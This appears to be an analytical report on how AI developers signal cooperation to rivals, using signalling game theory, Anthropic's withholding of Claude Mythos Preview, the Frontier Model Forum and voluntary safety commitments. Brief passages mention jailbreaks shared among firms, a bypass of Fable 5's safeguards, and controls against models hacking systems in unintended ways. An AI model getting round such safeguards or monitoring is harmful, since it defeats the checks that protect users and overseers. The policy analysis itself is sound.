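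None of this shows that Amodei's explanation is untrue. A delay would normally hurt a developer that cared only about winning more than one that feared a race, so it is at least some evidence that Anthropic is cooperative. Suppose that 60% of cooperative developers in Anthropic's position would have waited, and that 30% of rivalrous ones would have waited for commercial reasons. The delay would then raise an observer's estimate of the probability that Anthropic is cooperative from 40% to about 57%, a modest increase. A rival could make even this inference only once it knew that Anthropic had a model ready for release.

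Outsiders could see more when Anthropic held back a later model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document on Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release publicly because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Rivals therefore had a detailed description of what Anthropic was withholding. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies so that defenders could prepare. But that access may have had commercial value, and any developer might fear liability if criminals used its model. The decision is therefore better evidence of caution about misuse than of Anthropic's attitude to its competitors.

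### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A party making a sincere threat usually gains more from being believed than one that is bluffing. In Fearon's setting, the resolved leader values the territory more, so she will give up more to keep it. A promise of restraint reverses this, because a party that plans to exploit the other side's trust gains more from that trust than an honest one does.

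*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a situation in which the United States is about to develop AI so powerful that it could threaten another country's survival, and an adversary may start a war to prevent this. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and it sends a signal. The adversary then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

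Suppose that each side would lose 4 in a war, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 3 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained type would accept a cost of up to 4 for a signal that prevents the war. The aggressive type would accept up to 7, because it avoids the war and gains 3 afterwards. It will therefore match any sunk cost that the restrained type would accept. The same holds for instalment costs, and Patell and Guest prove that neither kind of cost can separate the types in their model.

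Kydd's reassuring gesture can distinguish trustworthy actors from exploiters because an exploiter who makes it must give up an immediate chance to cheat. Simply spending money doesn't require that sacrifice. A developer that wants to reassure a rival should therefore give up something that only a hostile developer would want badly, such as a chance to use the rival's confidential information.

A penalty for breaking the promise works differently. If exploiting the advantage is worth 3 and the penalty is 5, even an aggressive United States keeps its word. Both types accept the penalty, so the adversary doesn't learn which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. In this model, a penalty can separate the types only if the aggressive one would rather go to war now than hold an advantage it can't use. Similarly, a large enough penalty can give an AI developer good reason to rely on a competitor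 that is still hostile to it.

### When the gain or the leader changes

The penalty has to exceed what the sender would gain by breaking its promise at the time it is tempted to do so, which may be years after it made the promise. A penalty of 5 deters a sender who would gain 3. If a breakthrough raises the gain to 20, the sender nets 15 by breaking the promise, so the penalty no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The penalty may also come to matter less, because a sum that is large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer.

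A rival that foresees this will discount the promise. Suppose the rival gains 1 by relying on a promise that holds and loses 12 by relying on one that fails. If it puts the chance of a breakthrough at 5%, relying on the promise gains it 0.35 on average. At 10%, relying on the promise loses it 0.3 on average, so it should not do so even though the promise would hold nine times in ten.

The other difficulty Patell and Guest raise is the type-shift problem, in which the sender's goals change. New leaders may take office, or existing ones may become more ambitious as power comes within reach. A new leader who values the original advantage at 8 instead of 3 would break a promise backed by a penalty of 5, even without a breakthrough.

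They also find that an adversary stays peaceful if the chance that a restrained leadership turns aggressive is no more than the cost of war divided by what the adversary would lose if the United States exploited its advantage. If war costs 4 and the loss is 20, the adversary can accept a chance of up to one in five. The formula applies only if an aggressive leadership would exploit the advantage. If the penalty is larger than anything such a leadership could gain, a change of leader does no harm, so it makes sense to set the penalty well above that gain.

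Patell and Guest stress that partial or temporary reassurance may be enough in practice, because an adversary may doubt that the United States will ever gain such an advantage, or may expect to catch up soon.

One of their more speculative proposals is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the parties can make it as large as they need. Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

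- The owner can wait until it has its property back and then break the promise. They suggest placing AI chips in another jurisdiction indefinitely, while the owner goes on using them remotely.
- A deposit large enough to deter may be too large for any government to accept, and a breakthrough could still make it look small.
- An aggressive state could take the deposit back by force, though it would have to do so before the holder destroyed it.

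Another option is to make the harmful act impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But the adversary would have to verify that the known systems cannot help with it and that no secret ones exist, and neither is easy.

### What carries over to companies

Patell and Guest's model is about states, and AI companies differ from states in ways that both help and hurt. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, companies may also view the costs of signalling differently than governments do.

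The problem of copied sunk costs is almost the same for AI developers. A developer that plans to race ahead gains more from a rival's pause than one that plans to pause as well, so it would pay more for a gesture that brings the pause about. A large donation to safety research is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. The stakes are usually lower, however, because a developer that fails to reassure its rivals faces a harder race rather than a war.

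Courts make penalties and deposits more practical for companies. A developer with a breakthrough cannot lawfully seize a deposit held by a trustee, and a contract still binds the developer after a new chief executive arrives, which reduces the type-shift problem. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. Antitrust law may also forbid competitors from promising each other to hold back products. A promise to a customer or a charitable foundation might avoid the antitrust problem, provided the other party would refuse to cancel it at the developer's request.

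A deposit of shares might also help with power shifts. Suppose a developer worth 50 deposits shares worth 5, and a breakthrough then raises its value to 250. The shares are now worth 25, more than the 20 the developer would gain by breaking its promise, whereas a cash deposit would still be worth 5. This works only if the share price rises along with the gain from breaking the promise, and if the people who make the decision care about the shareholders' loss.

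It is doubtful that investors would impose audience costs on a developer that broke a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and shareholders have a similar reason to forgive a chief executive whose broken promise wins the market. Staff may be less forgiving, because some joined because of such promises and can leave. But if AI takes over more of the research, their departure will hurt the developer less, which is another form of power shift. How far rivals should rely on these audiences to punish a broken promise also depends on how developers have treated earlier promises, and that record covers only a few years.

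For a developer that wants to show a rival that it will keep to an agreed limit, possible acts of each kind include:

| Kind of cost | Possible act by a developer | Does breaking its word cost it more than keeping it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Gives large customers the right to cancel their contracts if it releases a model without an agreed outside test | Yes, if customers use the right | Customers may prefer the new model |
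| Sunk cost | Builds a testing centre and gives it to a university | No | A rivalrous developer that expects a large gain from trust will do the same |
| Instalment cost | Signs a ten-year contract, which it cannot cancel, to pay for outside monitoring of its AI chips | Not through the payments alone | Rivals may discount payments that lie far in the future |
| Reducible cost | Places shares with a trustee, who returns them after an agreed period if it has kept to the limit | Yes | The developer may wait for the shares to come back, or the gain may outgrow them |

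## For whom is a cooperative gesture meant?

Customers, staff, investors and legislators see most of what an AI developer does in front of its rivals, and the developer often has more to gain from impressing them than from impressing a competitor. An observer who treats every friendly act as a message between rivals will therefore misread many of them. For example, a company that accepts outside audits a month before a hearing may be trying to persuade legislators that they needn't pass a law. If so, the audits show that the company fears the law, but they are little evidence that it wants to cooperate with its rivals, because a developer that would gladly ruin its competitors may fear the law just as much.

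Rosenstock argues that what a signal communicates depends on who receives it and what they believe about the sender's motives. When a developer accepts an audit, observers can correctly draw different conclusions. A bank may conclude that the model is reliable enough to buy, and an engineer with several job offers may conclude that the management takes safety seriously. A rival may learn only that the developer can spare the time.

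Rosenstock also warns that a misleading signal isn't necessarily dishonest, since the people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere. Companies also send signals unintentionally, because observers can draw conclusions from anything they see. Knowing whom a gesture was meant for is therefore not enough to determine what a rival can infer from it. The intended audience still matters because the sender usually expects its reward from that audience, and if the reward is large enough, hostile developers will make the gesture as well as friendly ones.

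### How a second audience changes a claim

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two situations holds and makes a free, unverifiable claim about it to two receivers, who each act on what they believe. In private, a receiver can believe the claim if the sender does at least as well by telling her the truth as by lying, whichever situation holds. In public, the sender has to tell both receivers the same thing, so they can believe the claim if he does at least as well in total by telling them both the truth as by lying to them both, whichever situation holds.

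Suppose a developer has decided either to hold back its next model or to launch it, and nobody else knows which. It always wants its rival to expect restraint, because the rival may then slow down, and it always wants investors to expect a launch. Customers plan around what it tells them and cause trouble if it misleads them. These invented numbers give the developer's gain from telling the truth rather than lying:

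| Audience | Gain if it will hold back | Gain if it will launch | Can the audience believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival alone | 3 | −3 | No |
| Large customers alone | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Rival and large customers | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Small customers alone | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Rival and small customers | 4 | −1 | No |
| Investors alone | −2 | 5 | No |
| Rival and investors | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The rival should ignore anything the developer tells it in private. It can believe a public claim that large customers also hear, because the developer would lose more by hiding a launch from those customers than it would gain by fooling the rival. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. Small customers matter too little to stop the developer from lying about a launch when the rival is listening, so they cannot believe a public claim, even though they could have trusted the same claim in private. Farrell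 and Gibbons call this subversion. Investors and the rival tempt the developer to lie in opposite directions, so both can believe a public claim although neither could believe a private one.

Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender who has reason to be honest with each receiver in private also has reason to be honest in public, but the reverse does not hold. The result depends on there being only two possible situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three types of sender, a sender can sometimes convey information in private when no public claim is credible. A laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, confirmed that adding a second audience changes communication between a sender and the first audience.

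Even a developer that could make a credible public claim may prefer to stay vague. Suppose that without new information, the rival will hold back to be safe and investors will keep funding a launch. In the last row of the table, a developer that will hold back gets 1 from honesty and 3 from silence, while one that will launch gets 2 from honesty and 5 from silence. Silence is worth more because each audience then does what the developer wants. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who may keep both from leaving by not revealing which is ahead. A developer's public statement about the pace of AI may serve the same purpose if it commits the developer to nothing.

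### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Legislators and their voters are often the audience with the most to offer. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat a new law much as economists treat a competitor's entry into a market. People who want the law must bear the cost of campaigning for it, and firms can deter them by restraining themselves first.

For example, suppose a strict law is worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it costs 6. If firms do nothing, campaigning brings a net gain of 4. If they voluntarily take precautions worth 4, the law would add only 6, which no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign. If a scandal lowers the cost of campaigning to 3, firms have to offer precautions worth 7. If the cost rises to 10, they don't need to offer anything.

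This account predicts that gestures will cluster when legislation threatens, grow more generous as it becomes more likely and fade once the threat passes, regardless of how the firms feel about one another. Consistent with this, Maxwell and colleagues found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by the growing membership of conservation groups. That measure is imperfect because members of such groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, and firms may have been responding to them as such. Some restraint will also outlast the threat, because a firm that has bought cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it. The decline should be easier to see in acts that cost something every month, such as keeping a product off the market.

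Later experiments support the idea that voluntary restraint can prevent a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that fairly modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Competitors that dislike each other therefore have a reason to act together and press the others to join. The White House accord of September 2026 could have come from a wish to avoid regulation as easily as from goodwill.

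### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

Several audiences could have prompted Anthropic's decision of 7 April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release, which makes it a hard case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, did not require the restriction. Selected partners received access for cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125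 per million output tokens.

Anthropic presents the decision as caution, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* finds its case credible. On this reading, partners needed time to fix their software before criminals got similar models.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the Mythos announcement marketing and sums up the routine as "scare, hype, release". He recalls that OpenAI staff who later moved to Anthropic helped write the 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathises with such cynics but accepts that the model's abilities probably justified a careful release.

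R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably contributed. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and a manager explained that the company had to ration capacity. Its chat service had been unavailable for about 27 hours over 90 days, an uptime of 98.73%.

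The decision may also have been a message to government, though no one seems to have argued for this reading. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic as saying that it was discussing the model with American officials and that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic had a reason to seek the government's goodwill, since it had recently clashed with the Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

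Later events help to compare the four readings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in an update of 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards against hacking infrastructure and sensitive biological questions. Earlier partners received Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, under an arrangement with the US government. Soon afterwards someone found a way round Fable's safeguards. The government then barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply, as Stratechery recounts.

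| Reading | Who holds it | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Anthropic; Understanding AI | Defenders get access first, and the public version has safeguards against the same dangers | Both happened, but the safeguards soon proved imperfect |
| Marketing | Marcus; Stratechery in part | Alarm, followed before long by a paid release | A paid release came after nine weeks |
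| Shortage of computing power | R&D World | Few users and high prices until capacity grows | A later public model cost 60% less, but limits on dangerous uses remained |
| Message to government | No clear advocate | Briefings for officials, then better treatment | Officials cooperated on Mythos 5, then forced its withdrawal |

Caution best explains which restrictions Anthropic kept. A wish to save computing power would not explain why partners had to use the model only for cybersecurity, or why the looser version remained with vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page, as updated on 6 October, access to advanced cyber abilities is still tied to a verification programme. The price comparison is weak evidence of a computing shortage because it comes from a personal site, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and concerns Fable 5.1, a later model that may have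 been cheaper to run.

The quick public release is weaker evidence for the marketing reading than Marcus suggests. In April Anthropic had already called the safe use of Mythos-class models at scale its "eventual goal", according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. But Anthropic did gain commercially. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* promotes Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code, alongside the defensive work. The readings are compatible, since a company that sincerely fears misuse can also welcome publicity and less load on its servers.

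The four readings reveal little about how Anthropic regards its competitors. More direct evidence comes from what Stratechery describes as the most controversial part of the Fable 5 launch. Anthropic built in hidden limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models, on the ground that other developers might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. After criticism, Anthropic made the limits visible, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model and notifies the user. Stratechery concludes that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a developer could impose these limits out of fear of careless competitors or simply out of a desire to win.

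### Four tests of a gesture

An observer can ask four practical questions about a gesture that seems to address a rival:

- Could the rival observe it?
- Does the rival gain from it?
- Did the developer time it to a hearing, a bill or a share sale?
- Would the developer have done it in private?

Mythos Preview meets the requirement that a cooperative gesture be observable, because Anthropic published its account of the model. But visibility alone is weak evidence of cooperation, since advertising is also visible.

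Rivals also benefited. Google could use Mythos to repair its software, and every other developer had nine weeks in which the public could not buy it. But Anthropic's customers depend on Google's browser and Microsoft's operating system, so helping those companies also protected Anthropic's business. Help that only a rival could use would be better evidence of goodwill.

Timing can greatly change how much a gesture reveals about a developer. Suppose that 70% of cooperative developers and 60% of rivalrous ones would offer outside audits just before a vote in Congress, but only 50% of cooperative developers and 10% of rivalrous ones would do so in a quiet month. An observer who thinks a developer is 40% likely to be cooperative should raise that to about 44% if the offer comes before the vote and to about 77% if it comes in the quiet month. Some bill or funding round is nearly always near, so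 a coincidence of dates means little unless the developer could easily have acted at another time. Anthropic's timing had an ordinary explanation, since it had begun using an early version of the model internally on 24 February and had then learned what the model could do.

We can't know whether Anthropic would have withheld Mythos in private. It did take one precaution before any public announcement, a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely. That suggests real concern about the model's behaviour, but again not about competitors. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone tells her in private what he could have said in public. A private favour can't be a bid for publicity, but it can still be self-interested, as when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warned one another about model copying. A gesture that passes all four tests may therefore reflect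 a shared interest rather than less enmity.

### Public gestures can still bind

A gesture that a developer makes for the public can still be useful to a rival. In the example of the two audiences, the rival could rely on what the developer told large customers, but not on anything it said in private. The same is true when a developer ties its own hands. It may promise its customers an outside test only to increase sales, but if they would leave over a broken promise, a rival can plan on the test taking place.

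A rival can rely on a promise made to another audience only if the promise is definite enough for that audience to recognise a breach and the audience wants what the rival wants. Anthropic's announcement in April met neither condition very well. It ruled out a general release of one model but left the company free to sell a similar one whenever it judged the safeguards adequate. Customers waiting for such a model would hardly have complained if it had come sooner. A promise to give the Glasswing partners six months before any public release would have bound Anthropic more tightly, because the partners would have noticed an early launch and had good reason to object.

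## What does membership of the Frontier Model Forum show?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Google's copy of their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists safety research, technical evaluations and a public library of solutions among the Forum's purposes. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies, none of them Chinese, were still the only members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee.

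Membership does not match what developers say about cooperation. Meta belongs to the Forum, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, although xAI is not a member. He gave up nothing by doing so, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what xAI would do. Still, an observer who went by membership alone would have guessed both companies' positions wrongly.

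### What it takes to join

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Forum's membership page, it must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks and support outside evaluations. It needs a safety review process that may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

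A large developer would do most of this anyway to satisfy customers and governments. A company can meet even the condition about reviews, which looks the most demanding because delays reduce sales, without ever delaying anything. It only needs a process that could lead to a delay.

The three years of funding are a small instalment cost. The membership page gives no amount, but Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the first of those years and $3 million in the second. If the six members paid all of the $3 million in equal shares, each paid $500,000. Anthropic's share offering raised more than 160,000 times as much. A rivalrous developer could easily afford this expense, so paying it does not distinguish a rivalrous developer from a cooperative one.

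The AI Safety Fund is larger, at $12 million. The four founders set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used one of these grants to build a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test. Each founder therefore got research that it needed while splitting the cost with its rivals and several foundations, which is a good bargain for a hostile developer too.

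Members' experts have also contributed to technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, design safeguards and use outside assessors. Outsiders can use these reports as a standard for judging a member. But neither the membership criteria nor the annual report mentions any expulsion or any penalty for a member that falls short. All six companies that had joined by 2024 were still members two years later.

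Four of the Forum's six board members work in policy or external affairs, so governments are probably an important audience. But the Forum is not simply a lobby, and Meserole notes that it has a policy against lobbying.

### What members tell one another

A company's membership is public, but most of what it does for other members is confidential. The main channel is the agreement of March 2025. Experts and lawyers from the member firms spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

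- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by letting a model act autonomously.

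Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives no figures for how much each member sent, and because sharing is voluntary, a member can read every warning without sending any.

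Warning a rival about a jailbreak is better evidence of goodwill if the jailbreak works only on the rival's model. A hostile developer would rather keep quiet about such a jailbreak and let the rival be embarrassed. But even a hostile developer has reason to report a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, in exchange for similar reports, because it threatens the whole industry.

A developer gives up the most when it reports on capabilities. If it warns others that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, it also reveals how far it has got. This makes the report more informative about the sender, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how far rivals have got can also make the race more dangerous.

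Only the recipients can make these distinctions. After a year of messages, Google may have good grounds for an opinion of OpenAI that no outside observer could form. Members can also stop sending warnings to a firm that misuses them, so each member has a reason to handle the information properly. That penalty protects the exchange of information, but it does not stop a member from racing ahead with a dangerous model.

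Developers that want to cooperate may also share little if they are unsure what the law allows. The Forum describes its channel as secure, confidential and compliant with antitrust law, but Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control rules. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also calls for clearer protections.

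### Does a common opponent explain the exchange?

The reported exchange on model copying responds to a real threat. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies copying capabilities from American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill the same month to identify and punish such copying.

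The timing suggests that this opponent prompted the exchange. The agreement had existed since March 2025. In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published material on the copying within eleven days of one another, as the references in Meserole's testimony show. By April the three were sharing information on it, a collaboration that Bloomberg called rare. Growing trust would not explain why the exchange followed the attacks so closely, and it should also have led the firms to share information on matters where they have no common opponent.

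That inference is limited because the firms may have shared other things that nobody leaked. Chinese copying also does not explain why members were exchanging jailbreaks before April. A more likely reason is the threat from criminals who misuse any company's model, which, like copying, affects all the members.

The firms may also have been signalling to Congress. Meserole argued that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes copying a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss. Firms that want the government's help have a reason to show that they are already cooperating.

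A common opponent can still lead firms to begin trusting each other, because each learns whether the others handle its messages properly. The exchange would be better evidence of trust if it continued after the copying stopped.

### When joining a body commits or informs

States have joined and broken enough agreements to give some idea of what membership shows. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments about 25% of the time when war breaks out. She also cites Yoram Haftel's finding that foreign investment responds to investment treaties that both states have ratified, but not to those they have only signed.

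Martin models joining an institution as both a commitment and a signal. One state joins or stays out. A second state decides whether to cooperate with the first, which then keeps its word or cheats. The institution can penalise cheating and can also charge for entry. Reliable states gain more from cooperation than unreliable ones, but without a penalty both types would cheat.

Suppose that cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable developer and 2 to an unreliable one, and that cheating a cooperative rival is worth 8 to either, less the penalty. These invented numbers give the following results:

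| Penalty | Gain from cheating | Who cheats after joining | Entry cost that keeps out only the unreliable type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Both | None |
| 3 | 5 | The unreliable type | Between 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 4 | The unreliable type | Between 4 and 6 |
| 5 | 3 | The unreliable type | Between 3 and 6 |
| 7 | 1 | Neither | None needed |

With a penalty of 4, an entry cost of 5 keeps out unreliable developers but not reliable ones. An unreliable developer would pay 5 to gain 4, while a reliable one would come out ahead by 1. An entry cost of 7 would keep everyone out. If entry costs only 1, both kinds would join. Suppose a rival gains 4 from cooperation and loses 6 when cheated. It should then rely on all members only if it already thinks a member is at least 60% likely to be reliable.

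The first row shows that a high entry cost alone does not separate honest developers from those who would cheat, much as Patell and Guest found for sunk costs. An entry cost can separate them if a penalty reduces the gain from cheating below the value of honest cooperation. The Forum has a low entry cost and no published penalty, so membership alone should barely change a rival's belief about a developer.

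Evidence from the chemical industry supports this. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after the Bhopal disaster, and required its members to adopt codes for managing safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

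Other voluntary programmes have done better. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits but not the publication of their results. It found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified ones. The paper treats such programmes as clubs whose members share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. Some firms will want the reputation without doing the work, and audits, disclosure and penalties are ways to stop them. In this case, audits alone seem to have helped.

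The comparison with AI is loose, because a model's safety cannot be measured the way toxic emissions can. With six members, the Forum is also too small for the statistical methods used in these studies. But its published criteria call for evidence at entry and do not mention regular audits afterwards, so it is closer to early Responsible Care than to ISO 14001.

### A standards body with stronger powers

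Three members of the Forum want a body that does more than the Forum does. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-backed body in July. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

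The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. At the end of September the authority was still a plan, and its founders had not set out its enforcement powers.

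According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority should test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

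The founders' model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so a broker cannot escape a penalty by resigning and carrying on as before. Members of a voluntary AI authority could resign to avoid any penalty worse than leaving, which would limit how far penalties could deter them, unless they had signed contracts with long notice periods or deposited money in advance.

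A binding test would make joining more costly for a rivalrous developer than for a cooperative one if the authority could hold back models that failed, because a developer that meant to cut corners would expect more delays than a careful one. Publishing failures would have a similar effect because customers and insurers would react to them, and the authority would not have to collect fines. But publication might also tempt members to hide incidents, so auditors would need access to internal records. If the authority did use fines, they would have to grow with the value of the model to avoid the power-shift problem.

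The founders must also be able to fail the tests. In 李's account, critics fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers. A standard that the founders already meet and their competitors do not would demand nothing new of the founders, and it would help a developer that wanted to weaken its rivals. In Martin's model, an unreliable state never gains from a higher entry cost. By that reasoning, a founder that argued for tests it might fail would give the other two better evidence of its intentions than it would by joining.

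## What do jointly signed commitments show?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum pay dues and contribute staff time, whereas a developer can sign a joint pledge without giving up anything. Between 2023 and 2026, governments collected developers' signatures on three main texts.

### The three texts

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They made a weaker commitment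 on warning one another, promising only to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments".

The commitments were also narrow in scope, since promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A developer could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without red-teaming it and still comply. For the September signers, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

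The second text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in May 2024 at an AI summit co-hosted by the UK and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signers, along with Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the second promise is much harder to check because each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

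On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

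- Internal controls monitor its models and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The terms of the three texts compare as follows:

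| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later more | 6 companies |
| By when | At once, until regulations replace the commitments | Risk thresholds left for the next summit, in France | No dates at signing |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though outsiders can read the frameworks | An auditor that each company chooses, and its own board |
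| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

### How well did signers keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

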